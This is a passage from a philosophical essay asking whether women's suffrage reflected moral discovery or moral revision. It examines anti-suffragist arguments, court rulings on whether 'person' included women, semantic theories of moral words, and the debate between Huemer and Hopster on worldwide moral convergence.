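A. V. Dicey, a leading authority on the British constitution, later conceded much of this, although he published a book against votes for women in 1909. *On Anti-Suffragist Arguments*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell's reply to the book, quotes Dicey's admission that Parliament did not give women's wishes on matters of vital concern to them all the attention they deserved. Dicey also accepted that trade unions had received better treatment since working men gained the vote. Russell thought that this admission defeated Dicey's whole case. That goes too far, because Dicey could still say that other dangers outweighed the neglect, but he could no longer say that women lost nothing by having no vote.

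People who call for household voting today make an argument similar to James Mill's. One objection is that a wife whose husband always voted exactly as she wished would still have no say of her own. James Mill's essay cannot account for this objection, because he cared only whether the right interests were served.

### Experience, force and the good of the country

The novelist Mary Ward (Mrs Humphry Ward) and a group of other women opposed women's suffrage because of the division of labour between men and women. In *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage* (1889), Ward accepted women's education and welcomed their votes for school boards and the boards that ran poor relief. But only men did the work of the army, navy, mines, railways and merchant fleet. Ward argued that people judge well when they have experience of a matter and help carry out what they decide, and that women could never have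 enough experience to judge foreign or colonial policy.

Ward's argument fails Condorcet's test, because most male voters in 1889 had never commanded a ship or governed a colony, and nobody asked them to prove that they understood such things. Ward also wrote that women's emancipation had reached the limits set by their physical constitution. Those limits matched the law in 1889 almost exactly, so her claim looks much more like an example of Mill's point about custom than a finding about women's bodies.

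Ward's opponents could use the Appeal itself as evidence of women's ability. The Spectator's *The Women's Protest Against Women's Suffrage* (1889) predicted that the suffrage leader Millicent Fawcett would say nothing had done more than the Appeal to establish women's intellectual claim to the vote. The article praised the protest highly but argued that the vote did not rest on intellectual capacity, so evidence of women's ability did not change its position. If the vote did rest on capacity, it added, there would be no decent case for giving it to male householders either.

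Dicey denied that anyone had a right to vote. He thought that the state grants votes for the good of the community, and that on this question justice and expediency were the same. His strongest argument began from the premise that government ultimately depends on physical strength, which men have more of. If all adults could vote, women would be the majority, and they might pass a law that most men detested. The men might then refuse to obey, and nobody could force them to.

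Russell answered that women would not vote as a group, because their opinions would divide much as men's did. The argument would also have justified denying the vote to the poor, since the richer third of the nation could hire an army and defeat the rest. Weaker people also need the protection of a vote more. Dicey objected too that many women did not want the vote, but Russell noted that Dicey had already said the question was whether it would benefit England, not what women wished.

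According to *The Instinct of Every Real Woman* (O'Carroll, 2014), the most active organised opponents of women's suffrage in the United States between 1868 and 1920 were women, so men's self-interest can't explain all the opposition. Some of these women thought they had more influence by staying out of party politics, and others saw the vote as an extra burden on people who already had enough to do.

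### Refuted or dropped?

| Opponents' premise | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Fathers and husbands protect women's interests when they vote | Refuted as a general claim, partly by Dicey's own admission |
| Women can never learn enough to judge foreign policy | Refuted, since women have run foreign ministries and governments |
| People should vote only on matters they have experience of | Dropped, though nobody had applied it consistently to men |
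| Men would refuse to obey laws passed by women's votes | Refuted so far, since no country has divided in this way |
| Government depends in the end on force | Still widely believed, but no longer a common reason for limiting the vote |
| Political equality would make women lose their dignity and special mission | Mostly dropped, since it depends on what one values in women's lives |

The factual-correction reading explains the refuted premises fairly well, but the dropped ones less well. No experiment showed that voters don't need experience of government or that force is irrelevant to the franchise. People stopped treating these considerations as reasons to exclude women, which is a change in moral judgement or in the idea of what a vote is for. A defender of discovery will say they had always been bad reasons, while a defender of revision can say they stopped mattering once people wanted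 something different from the vote.

Mill expected arguments alone to change few minds. When an opinion rests on feeling, he wrote, losing an argument only persuades people that the feeling must have some deeper ground, and they keep producing new arguments to replace the ones they lost. The Spectator's writer and Dicey both partly fit this description, since they conceded important points but kept their conclusion. But we would need to follow the same people over many years to be sure it fits. Ward and Dicey may have held all their reasons from the start, and someone who sincerely holds several reasons can give up some of them without changing sides.

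### From justice to usefulness

The historian Aileen Kraditor argued in *The Ideas of the Woman Suffrage Movement* (1965) that American campaigners changed their main argument. In the nineteenth century they appealed to justice, claiming that women had the same right to vote as men. In the early twentieth century they turned to what Kraditor called expediency, the good that women would do with their votes. If she was right, campaigners began by arguing as the discovery reading predicts and ended closer to what the revision reading predicts.

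Later historians have kept the distinction but doubt the dates. Newman (2015), in *Reflections on Aileen Kraditor's Legacy*, reports that specialists no longer believe in a firm divide between the two periods. The sociologist Holly McCammon and her colleagues found that arguments about reform increased markedly between 1909 and 1915, but that arguments from justice prevailed again afterward. A lasting change of moral outlook would hardly reverse in a few years, so the increase looks more like a change of tactics.

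Individual campaigners also used both kinds of argument. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the largest American suffrage organisation, consistently appealed to both natural rights and the general good, according to *Suffrage in the 20th Century*, an encyclopedia article on the movement's leaders. The article adds that "expediency" can be misleading, because most campaigners sincerely believed that women's votes would benefit the public. Condorcet had done something similar in 1790. He said that expediency could never justify an injustice, pointing out that people had used it to defend slavery and torture, but he still answered the objections based on expediency.

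Kraditor also showed that a movement to extend democracy contained racist and undemocratic elements, and most scholars now accept this. Some white campaigners argued that white women's votes would offset those of Black or immigrant men. Kraditor associated such claims mainly with the later period, but campaigners were already making them in the 1860s. A reviewer in The American Scholar notes that Stanton opposed the Fifteenth Amendment, which protected Black men's right to vote but left women out, and that her arguments against "manhood suffrage" matched the bigotry of party politics at the time. Newman writes that Kraditor knew about these earlier claims but did not think them relevant to the later change.

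Arguments from justice could contain the same prejudice. In her preface to Condorcet, Vickery appealed to women's just rights and also complained that Black men in the United States and Maori men in New Zealand had citizenship rights that "Anglo-Saxon" women lacked. So campaigners who spoke of justice didn't necessarily believe in equality for everyone.

Historians disagree about how central racism was to the movement. The historian Ginzberg, who reviewed the same book as The American Scholar, rejects the idea that it was a side issue or just a concession to the times. She points out that Black women refused to separate the vote from racial justice, and that many of these women joined the campaign because Black men in the South were disenfranchised. Sapiro (2020), in *Power and Fragility of Social Movement Coalitions*, warns against the opposite mistake of portraying the white suffrage organisations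 as almost purely racist. She also says it is quite wrong to think people had to choose between supporting abolition and women's suffrage.

Stanton's case is hard to explain on the discovery reading. If she had discovered that all persons have a claim to political equality, it is odd that she argued so harshly against enfranchising some before others. A realist can answer that, like many discoverers, she grasped part of the truth. The revision reading more easily explains her as someone pressing her own group's needs, but it doesn't explain as well why she had spoken of universal rights. Black women who demanded both reforms at once were more consistent than she was, whichever reading is correct.

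### What the campaigners thought they were doing

Vickery wrote that the principle of equal rights must look equally compelling to any intelligent person who wants just government. She was struck by how closely Mill's arguments resembled Condorcet's and thought they could hardly have been different. We would expect this from someone who believes that women's claim is a truth to be discovered. But Mill knew and admired some of Condorcet's work, so the resemblance is not good evidence that the two men reached the same truth independently.

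Russell wanted the same law but gave a different reason why it was just. He agreed with Dicey that, in abstract ethics, there is no natural right to vote. He thought that placing a special disability on one class of people is an evil in itself and also causes resentment on one side and arrogance on the other, so only a very large and certain gain could justify it. Although he rejected natural rights, he was not a pragmatist, because at the time he believed there were objective moral facts about good and bad.

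Vickery and Russell can't both have been right about what made women's exclusion unjust, and possibly neither was. A doctor may prescribe a treatment that works and be wrong about how it works. Similarly, the campaigners' writings are good evidence of what they thought they were claiming, but not of whether there was a moral fact for them to find.

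## Court rulings on whether "person" includes women

From 1868 onwards, women in several countries went to court to claim political rights under existing laws, arguing that words such as "man", "person" and "citizen" included them. These cases come closer to a direct test of the discovery and revision readings than speeches do, because judges had to decide what the words already meant and couldn't openly make a new rule. A ruling for the women looks like a finding that the law had included them all along, while a ruling against them left any change to lawmakers.

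| Case | Disputed words | Did they give women the right claimed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chorlton v Lings, England, 1868 | "Every man" | No |
| Minor v. Happersett, United States, 1875 | "Persons" and "citizens" | No, although women were both |
| Nairn v University of St Andrews, Scotland, 1909 | "Every person" | No |
| Persons Case, Canada, 1928 | "Qualified persons" | No |
| Persons Case on appeal, 1929 | "Qualified persons" | Yes |
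| Quinche, canton of Vaud, 1957 | "All the Swiss" | No |
| Rohner, canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, 1990 | "Citizens" and "other Swiss nationals" | Yes |

### Mill's amendment and the word "man"

In 1850 the British Parliament passed Lord Brougham's Act to shorten the language of statutes. Under it, masculine words in any Act also covered females unless the Act expressly provided otherwise. Hansard's *HC Deb 25 March 1867 vol 186 c467* records that the Liberal MP George Denman raised this rule when the government brought in a bill to give more men the vote. The bill used "man" instead of "male person", and he asked whether the government meant to enfranchise women. Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that he believed the bill did provide otherwise, but didn't say where.

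Mill proposed on 20 May 1867 to replace "man" with "person". His amendment covered only women who met the property qualification, which in practice meant widows and unmarried women, since a wife's property generally belonged to her husband. Rix (2025), in *‘The only really important public service I performed’*, notes that he appealed to the old maxim that taxpayers should be represented. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 20 May 1867 vol 187 cc779-852*, he answered the covered-interests argument by asking for a list of the women killed each year by their "male protectors", next to the sentences the men received. A third column would show how much property a thief had to steal to get the same sentence from the same judge.

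Mill's opponents talked a lot about married women, whom the amendment did not cover. Samuel Laing said that most people might not be able to give a single argument against votes for women, but that he trusted their instinct over Mill's logic. The House rejected the amendment by 196 votes to 73. Rix gives the minority as 75 because she includes the two MPs who counted its votes.

Denman voted with Mill, although he thought the bill might already include women. He pointed out that another clause used "male person", which suggested that "man" had a wider meaning. On this reading, the amendment that Mill saw as a change in the law may only have clarified existing law.

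Section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act 1867* kept the word "man", giving the borough vote to "Every Man" who was of full age, met the property rules and was under no legal incapacity. In September 1868 a writer in The Spectator argued that, under the 1850 Act, women no longer had to show that "man" included them, because their opponents now had to find an express provision that it did not. The defeat of Mill's amendment to replace "man" with "person" didn't settle the matter. MPs might have rejected "person" because it meant the same as "man", as The Spectator suggested two weeks later, and lawyers were supposed to look for an Act's intention in its own words anyway.

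Four judges of the Court of Common Pleas decided the question that November and ruled against the women, in a case published in The Law Reports as *Chorlton, Appellant; Lings, Respondent*. Chief Justice Bovill thought women's suffrage would depart so strikingly from the common law, the rules built up by judges, that Parliament would not have introduced it just by writing "man". He concluded that Parliament had used the word to mean males. Mr Justice Willes added that an Act can provide something "expressly" even if its words only imply it.

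This is hard to reconcile with the 1850 Act, in which Parliament had said that masculine words should cover women unless there was an express exception. The judges found the exception in the masculine word itself. The phrase about legal incapacity gave them more support. The 1867 Act didn't define it, so the judges turned to the common law, under which women could not vote.

### Citizens who could not vote

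American women made a similar argument. The National Constitution Center describes a campaign called the New Departure, in which hundreds of women, Black and white, tried to vote between 1868 and 1875. They relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which makes everyone born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, and forbids states to limit the "privileges or immunities" of citizens. Virginia Minor tried to register in Missouri in October 1872. The registrar refused because the state constitution gave the vote to male citizens, and she sued him.

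The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Minor v. Happersett*. Chief Justice Morrison Waite agreed with Minor that women were persons and citizens. He thought they had been citizens since the country was founded, because they had always sued in the federal courts and could claim public land as citizens. But he took "citizen" to mean only a member of the nation. When the states adopted the Constitution, none of them let all its citizens vote. Some states in the 1870s also let foreigners vote if they had declared that they intended to become citizens.

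Waite found further evidence in the Fourteenth Amendment itself, which reduced the representation of any state that denied the vote to some of its adult "male inhabitants". If every citizen already had a right to vote, he asked, why penalize states only for excluding men? And why adopt the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbade states to deny citizens the vote because of race?

Waite's arguments about the legal text are good, but another of his arguments is more doubtful. The Constitution guarantees each state a republican form of government, and Waite reasoned that excluding women could not make a state unrepublican, because nearly all the original states had excluded them and everyone had accepted those states as republics. He treated these first examples of a republic as beyond criticism. If people could be wrong about what a republic requires, some of those examples might have been defective.

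New Jersey was the exception, because the wording of its first constitution included women. It gave the vote to "all inhabitants" who had enough property, and women kept the right until 1807.

Waite refused to consider whether women needed the vote. He wrote that his job was to say what the law was, and that others had the power to change it if it was wrong. We therefore can't tell from his ruling what he thought justice required. The ruling does show that extending the term "citizen" to women was not enough to give them the vote. Diderot had denied that women were really citizens, but Waite said they were full citizens and still had no right to vote.

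### "Every person" in Scotland

In Britain, the word "person", which Mill had wanted, also failed to secure women the vote. A Scottish Act of 1868 let graduates of certain universities elect their own member of parliament. It gave the vote to "every person" on the university's register who was of full age and under no legal incapacity. Universities later began to award degrees to women, whose names then went on the register. According to the University of Edinburgh, a group of these women asked for voting papers in 1906 and went to court when the registrar refused. Lord Salvesen, the first judge to hear the case, ruled against them.

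In a case that lawyers date to 1909, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court of appeal, held that a general word like "person" was not enough to remove women's legal incapacity at common law. Lord Loreburn, the Lord Chancellor, would not believe that Parliament had made a constitutional change "so momentous and far-reaching by so furtive a process".

Mill's amendment might therefore have failed in court even if Parliament had passed it. The English Act of 1867 had the same condition about legal incapacity, so judges could have read "every person" the same way. But they would have had less reason to call the change furtive after a public debate about it.

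### The Persons Case

The Canadian case was about appointments to the Senate. Canadian women could already vote and stand in federal elections, and in provincial elections everywhere except Quebec. Under section 24 of the British North America Act of 1867, Canada's constitution, the Governor-General was to summon "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1927 Emily Murphy, a magistrate in Alberta, and four other women asked the government to have the Supreme Court of Canada decide whether "persons" included women.

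In April 1928, all five judges of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that "person" did not include women, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Anglin and most of the others relied on the common-law rule that women could not hold public office, and on British cases such as Chorlton and Nairn. Justice Duff rejected this broad argument but thought that the wording of the 1867 Act, read closely, restricted senators to men.

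The women appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, which reversed the ruling in *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929). Lord Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, called the exclusion of women from public office "a relic of days more barbarous than ours". He suggested that the exclusion began because early tribal assemblies were meetings of armed men. He admitted that people would have taken "any person" in an Act several centuries old to mean males, but said this was because women were legally unable to hold office, not because the word "person" couldn't include them.

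Sankey then looked at how the 1867 Act used the word elsewhere. Two sections gave the vote in certain elections to every "male British subject", an odd choice of words if "person" already meant a male. Another section allowed "any person" to use English or French in the courts, and Parliament could hardly have meant this for men only. To anyone who asked why "person" should include women, he replied, "the obvious answer is why should it not". The other side therefore had to prove that women were excluded, and the judges thought it had failed.

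Lawyers remember the case mainly for Sankey's comparison of the Act to "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". Sharpe, in *The Persons Case and the Living Tree Theory of Constitutional Interpretation*, says that Sankey departed from a long line of cases and proclaimed a progressive theory of constitutional interpretation. Honickman (2019), in *The Original Living Tree*, describes the common Canadian argument that judges have since treated the constitution as able to evolve with social and economic conditions.

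On that account the case was a revision, but most of Sankey's argument doesn't depend on the tree metaphor. Four of the five reasons he listed at the end concern the word "person", its use in other sections and the statutes on interpreting masculine words. The other reason, that the Act was meant to provide a constitution for a "developing State", is closer to the metaphor's idea of growth. The passage about the tree introduces a point about Canada's freedom to run its own affairs and doesn't mention women.

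Sankey said earlier judges had decided "probably rightly" for other times and countries, and he didn't accuse them of misreading the old laws. He also said he wasn't deciding anything about women's rights, since no man or woman had a right to a seat in the Senate.

### Two Swiss rulings

Swiss women had been asking judges since the 1920s to read the word "Swiss" as including women. Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* mentions unsuccessful claims in 1923 and 1928. According to the Swiss Parliament, the federal government also rejected the reinterpretation proposed by women's associations in a 1951 report and insisted on a constitutional amendment.

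Antoinette Quinche and other women in the canton of Vaud tried again in the 1950s. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *BGE 83 I 173* (1957) quotes the disputed article, which gave political rights to "tous les Suisses" (all the Swiss) aged 20 or over. In French, the masculine plural can refer to men alone or to men and women together. The judges decided against Quinche because the people who wrote the constitution had clearly meant men, and said that any change was up to lawmakers and voters.

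In 1990 the same court ruled the other way about Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small canton whose voters met in an open-air assembly. The men there had just refused again to admit women. The judges held, with immediate effect, that the canton's words for citizens and other Swiss nationals included both sexes. They said courts should interpret laws to fit present circumstances and views as closely as possible, and give up an earlier interpretation when these had changed.

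The contrast with 1957 is smaller than it looks, because the later judges could apply a clause on equal rights for men and women that had been in the federal constitution only since 1981. They still had a real choice, because when Swiss men accepted women's suffrage in federal elections in 1971, the constitution left cantonal elections to the cantons. Before the referendum on the equality clause, the government had told voters that this exception would remain. The court decided that the later clause prevailed and pointed out that the canton had had nine years to comply.

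According to the Canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, its parliament voted unanimously the day before the ruling to urge the assembly to accept women's suffrage. The judges may therefore have been only a few months ahead of local opinion, though the men at the assembly had previously voted against suffrage. When women first attended the assembly in 1991, they joined the men in rejecting a proposal to abolish it.

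### Words that refer to something users may mistake

To say whether these rulings found or changed the meaning of "person", we need to know what determines a word's meaning. Most of the lawmakers who passed the Canadian Act of 1867 would probably have denied that a woman could be a senator. Whether "persons" in the Act could still include women depends on how much authority speakers have over what their own words mean.

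Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that speakers sometimes have little control over what their words refer to. People in 1700 called the liquid in rivers and rain "water" without knowing that it was H₂O. They would also have called another liquid water if it looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical make-up. Putnam thought they would have been mistaken, because "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the liquid they normally called water.

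Richard Boyd applied a similar idea to moral words in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). On his theory, a word refers to a property if the property influences how people use the word, so that what they say with it tends to become more nearly true of that property over time. He suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. On his account, these goods tend to support one another, and social conditions, including political democracy and egalitarian social relations, help them occur together.

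If "just" works in this way, women's exclusion could have been unjust in 1797 even though almost everyone who used the word thought otherwise. Human needs that they didn't fully understand would have partly influenced how they used it. The naturalist version of the discovery reading needs such a theory to explain how Fox and a modern feminist could be talking about the same justice.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a well-known objection to Boyd's theory in the early 1990s. They imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people are much like us and use "good" and "right" to decide what to do and to judge one another. In the example, the effects of actions on everyone's well-being influence how we use these words, while certain duties that hold whatever the consequences influence how the planet's inhabitants use them. On Boyd's theory, the two populations mean different things, so if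 we say that breaking a promise was right and they say it was wrong, both claims may be true. But most people feel that we would be disagreeing with them about what is right. By contrast, two explorers who learned that they had been using "water" for different liquids would stop arguing.

To adapt the case to the vote, suppose that in one society the use of "just" follows the needs of individuals, and in another it follows the stability of households. A man from the second society says it is just for only heads of households to vote. If Boyd is right, the man's claim may be true in his own language, and a suffragist from the first society who contradicts him has misunderstood him. It seems much more natural to say that they disagree.

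Boyd's defenders can reply that Fox and modern feminists belong to one continuous tradition, unlike the inhabitants of two planets. This helps, but the properties that influence how a tradition uses its words can change. We would need evidence that the same property influenced the use of "just" in 1797 and influences it now, and the word's continued use doesn't provide that evidence.

The Persons Case does not fit Putnam's model well. Nobody found out anything about the nature of women between 1867 and 1929 that showed they were persons, because everyone knew that already. A legal "person" also need not have a hidden nature. Companies are persons for many legal purposes because lawmakers and judges treat them as such. Someone who wants to call the 1929 ruling a discovery would do better to say that the judges worked out what the Act already implied, as an accountant may find an error in last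 year's figures without learning anything new about the business.

### Words that mean what people use them to mean

A simpler theory is that the way people use a word determines its meaning. "Bachelor" means an unmarried man because English speakers use it that way, and its meaning would change if most of them started applying it to unmarried women too. On this theory, "persons" in laws about public office meant only men in 1867 because lawyers used it that way, and the Privy Council changed its meaning.

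But the same lawyers used "persons" for both sexes in most other laws, including the section about English and French in the courts. So we have to decide whether "person" had a special male meaning in laws about office, or had its ordinary meaning while a separate rule kept women out. Sankey took the second view. On his account, the main change by 1929 was that legislatures had let women vote and sit in parliament. Someone who thinks a word's use fixes its meaning could therefore agree with him that "person" still meant the same thing.

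Chief Justice Anglin could also appeal to past use. Experienced lawyers in 1867 would have read any law about public office on the assumption that women were legally barred from it, and the British courts in Chorlton and Nairn had read general words the same way. Past use seems to support either side, depending on whether we look at how people used the word "person" or how they read whole laws about public office. If past use left the question open, the judges in 1929 had to make a choice that facts about use could not settle.

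### Arguing over how to use a word

David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell offer an explanation of disputes like this in "Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms" (2013). They discuss an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both speakers know that Secretariat was a horse and how fast he ran. They may even mean different things by "athlete", with one of them applying it only to humans. They still disagree, because each is recommending a way to use the word. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. The choice of meaning matters because we admire athletes and put them on lists of great sporting figures, so it affects who gets that honour.

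The idea also offers an answer to Moral Twin Earth. If people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words, the feeling that we disagree with the Twins doesn't show that "right" has one meaning on both planets. This removes an objection to Boyd, but it makes his theory less useful to someone who wants to say that Fox was wrong, and the feminists right, about the same property.

In the Persons Case, the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts, including that no woman had sat in a Canadian legislative council before 1867 and that women were human beings. They disagreed about how Canadian law should use "persons" in section 24, which would decide whether women could sit in the Senate. Sankey's question "why should it not" makes much more sense as a question about how to use the word from then on than as one about what it meant in 1867.

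The judges would have objected to this description. They believed they were interpreting a text, and they accepted limits that don't bind people who negotiate openly. Sankey, for example, couldn't have ruled that "male British subject" included women, however much he wanted to. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that people often negotiate without realising it. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any ruling on a disputed word will then look like a negotiation.

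Both main readings can use this theory. A pragmatist will say the better use of "person" is the one that solves more problems, which is close to what conceptual engineers have in mind. A realist can say that there are stance-independent reasons to use "person" in a way that includes women, and that the winning side recognised them. So even if the judges changed the word's meaning, they may have done so in response to a moral fact.

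### When later use settles earlier meaning

Henry Jackman has defended temporal externalism, the view that later use can help to settle what earlier speakers meant. He draws on an example from Mark Wilson, in which some islanders have never seen anything fly except birds and insects. If they first see an aeroplane flying overhead, they call it a bird, and afterwards they count aeroplanes as birds. If they first find one lying in the forest, they take it for a kind of house and never call it a bird. In either case they think they are using "bird" as they always have. On Jackman's view they can be right in both cases, because the earlier meaning was open and their later use settled it.

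On this account, the meaning of "persons" in the 1867 Act was not fully settled when Parliament passed it. Later events, including women's election to legislatures and the ruling of 1929, settled that the word had included women since 1867. This fits the way judges talk, since they normally declare what a law already means, not what it will mean from then on. A drawback is that the account makes the Canadian judges of 1928 wrong partly because of something that happened a year later. If the Privy Council had dismissed the appeal and everyone had accepted its decision, the Canadian judges might have been right.

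This isn't so odd in law, because a final court has authority to settle disputed meanings, but it is harder to accept for moral words. If later use settles what "just" meant in 1797, then women's exclusion was unjust at the time, as on the discovery reading. But its injustice would depend partly on how later generations used the word, so it would not be a stance-independent fact. And if every campaign for women's suffrage had failed, the exclusion might have been just. Jackman can reply that only some later uses are reasonable continuations of earlier ones. He would then have to explain why including women continued the old use of "just" better than excluding them did, and that brings back the original dispute.

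### From legal words to moral ones

Lawmakers can decide what a legal word covers. The British Parliament made "he" include "she" in 1850 by passing an Act, but no Act could make an unjust law just. Even people who think morality depends on human agreement don't think a vote in Parliament is enough to do that. So judges who disagree about what "person" meant in 1867 may agree completely about what women deserve. Waite allowed that a law could be wrong and still binding, and Sankey ruled that the word included women without claiming to address their rights.

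Most women gained the vote through new laws rather than new readings of old ones. Of the rulings in this section, only the one about Appenzell gave women a vote. British and American lawmakers ended the exclusion by changing the text, so judges never had to say that "man" or "citizen" had covered women voters all along. Campaigners who believed women already had a moral claim to the vote also needed an Act or an amendment once the courts had ruled against them, so legislation that looks like revision is also consistent with discovery.

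The judges' assumptions are better evidence of a moral change than their definitions. In 1868 and 1909 British judges assumed that women were excluded unless a statute unmistakably included them. By 1929 Sankey wanted a reason to exclude women. Condorcet in 1790 and Mill in 1869 had also placed the burden of proof on those who would exclude them. Part of the explanation for the change is legal, since Canadian women were already voters and legislators by the time of the appeal. But Sankey also called women's former exclusion barbarous, which neither their legal position nor the wording of the Act required, and he evidently expected his readers to agree.

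## Did separate societies reach the same view?

Almost every country that holds national elections now lets women vote in them. Michael Huemer has defended moral realism by pointing to worldwide agreement of this kind. His critics reply that countries had other reasons to end up with similar values, and that they influenced one another too much for their agreement to count as independent evidence.

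### Huemer's evidence

Huemer (2016) argued in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that societies all over the world have been moving towards liberal values, and that the best explanation is that these values are correct. He uses "liberal" only to mean the view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and nobody should use violence or coercion without good reason. He thinks nearly every moral philosopher today is a liberal in this sense.

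Women's suffrage is one of his examples. He dates it in each country by the first year women could vote in any election, and puts the start of the change around 1920. The dates for national elections are similar. The political scientist Dawn Teele reports in *Women & the Vote* (2020) that in 1880 virtually no women could vote at national level. The Isle of Man let some women vote for its own parliament in 1881, followed by New Zealand in 1893, Finland in 1906 and Norway, fully, in 1913. By 1930 more than thirty countries let women vote on the same terms as men. Nearly every Latin American country had enfranchised women by the 1960s, and many African countries did so that decade as they became independent. Liechtenstein did so only in 1984, thirteen years after Switzerland.

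Huemer's other examples go back further. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments stopped using torture to investigate crimes, and every country has now outlawed slavery. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were when he wrote. Britain and France gave up their empires, partly, Huemer argues, because the British had more of a conscience than earlier conquerors.

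He gives three reasons for thinking this is not just random drift. The changes concern many different issues but fit a single outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every country. The history of the franchise fits this pattern a little less neatly. Teele notes that by the mid-nineteenth century the few places where women had voted, such as New Jersey and parts of what is now Québec, had rewritten their rules to exclude them. So for about fifty years after Condorcet's article, the law on women's votes was, if anything, becoming more restrictive.

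### Why Huemer rejects the other explanations

Many philosophers think that evolution gave us our moral beliefs and that we would hold them whether or not they were true. Huemer answers with a trilemma:

1. Suppose liberal values have always helped people to leave more descendants. Then it is strange that they spread only in the last few centuries, after humans had existed for some two hundred thousand years.
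2. Suppose they have never helped. Then evolution may explain why people used to reject them, but not why people accept them now. A realist can happily agree that natural selection produced the old prejudices.
3. Suppose they have begun to help only recently. Then liberals must have been having more children than their opponents, and there is no sign of this. Racists did not start having smaller families in the 1960s.

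Huemer finds no independent reason to believe that the same genes make people illiberal when life is hard and liberal when they are secure. He points out that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else.

Culture changes much faster than genes, and Huemer accepts that most people today hold liberal views because they grew up with them. But he asks why so many cultures changed in the same way. A historian who explains the end of slavery by the rise of industry would still need separate explanations for women's suffrage and the decline of torture. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these different causes all favoured the same moral outlook.

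### Agreement in science and in ethics

Huemer thinks ethics has followed the same pattern as science. Where there are facts to find, he says, we should expect wide disagreement at first, more complicated theories later, and gradual agreement as people come across the evidence. For example, the ancient Egyptians thought the earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois thought a muskrat had made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back. Today astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela agree that the earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago.

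On Huemer's account, less biased people pull society towards the truth, usually in small steps because it is hard to think far outside one's own culture. John Locke argued for religious toleration in 1689 but refused to extend it to atheists, and people who had grown up with this limited toleration could then take the next step. Many suffrage laws also came in steps. Norway, for example, enfranchised women with property in 1907 and the rest in 1913. Condorcet fits this pattern less well because he took most of the steps at once.

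Huemer also argues that liberal beliefs don't seem to result from bias. We would expect people to favour their own group, so when they come to accept that everyone is equal, they have probably overcome a bias. This is plausible for the men who voted to share power with women, but less so for the women who demanded the vote, since they stood to gain from it.

A further puzzle is how the injustice of a law could explain its repeal, since Huemer doesn't think moral facts cause anything. He answers that we can explain an event by showing that it was to be expected. Applied to suffrage, his explanation of abolition becomes:

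1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Excluding women from the vote is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard it as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So they would probably give women the vote.

Huemer's argument depends almost entirely on its first step. He supports that step with his account of reformers, which assumes that some people can see moral truths, and with the worldwide trend, which his critics explain in other ways.

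### Hopster's reply

In *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019), the philosopher Jeroen Hopster mostly accepts that the trend is real, though he suspects that it partly reflects Huemer's choice of examples and a Western point of view. He agrees that evolution can't explain recent changes in values, but adds that few opponents of realism say it can. His main reply is that the changes in different societies were not independent of each other, so the coincidence needs no special explanation.

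The movements influenced one another. American campaigners for racial equality and for women's equality learned from each other's appeals to rights, even when they didn't support each other's cause. Countries also influenced one another by example, negotiation and force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 came out of long discussions at the United Nations rather than from dozens of governments reaching the same idea independently.

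Many countries also changed in similar ways that had nothing to do with morality. They grew richer, built factories and schools, and went through the same world wars. If moral rules help people live and work together, as Kitcher thinks, we should expect societies with similar problems to arrive at similar rules.

Huemer says that reasoning can't make people accept equality unless they have an intuition that the difference between insiders and outsiders doesn't matter. Hopster thinks the wish to be consistent can do much of what Huemer attributes to this intuition. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change her mind about one of them. Condorcet put his readers in the same position when he asked why they excluded women for failings they overlooked in men.

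But people can also become consistent by excluding more of their neighbours, as Hopster admits. To explain why they instead included more people, he appeals partly to historical experience, from which he says people can learn which norms lead to flourishing and which to suffering. This is a good answer to Huemer, who thinks we know moral truths by intuition, but a weak one to Railton and Luco, who would say that people who learn such things have learned moral facts.

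Hopster then argues that his own explanation is better than Huemer's. People knew the arguments against slavery long before abolition, but he thinks the campaign succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. The injustice of slavery doesn't explain why it ended when it did. The same goes for women's suffrage, since the arguments for it were in print by 1790 but no country gave women the vote until a century later.

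He also thinks that if moral truths were like difficult theorems, small groups of experts would have worked them out. Instead, we find groups of people demanding their due. Teele similarly says that some notable men helped the suffrage movement, but all its true leaders were women. Huemer could reply that those who suffer an injustice see it most easily, but then talent for abstract thought matters less than his account suggests.

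Hopster argues that if historians can explain the change without moral truths, they should leave those truths out of the explanation. This is a serious objection to the view that moral facts exist but cause nothing. The naturalist's moral facts are harder to leave out, because they consist of harms and benefits that are already part of historians' explanations.

### Cofnas's debunking explanation

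Hopster leaves open whether other values might just as easily have prevailed. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, thinks liberal values were always likely to spread, but for reasons unrelated to their truth.

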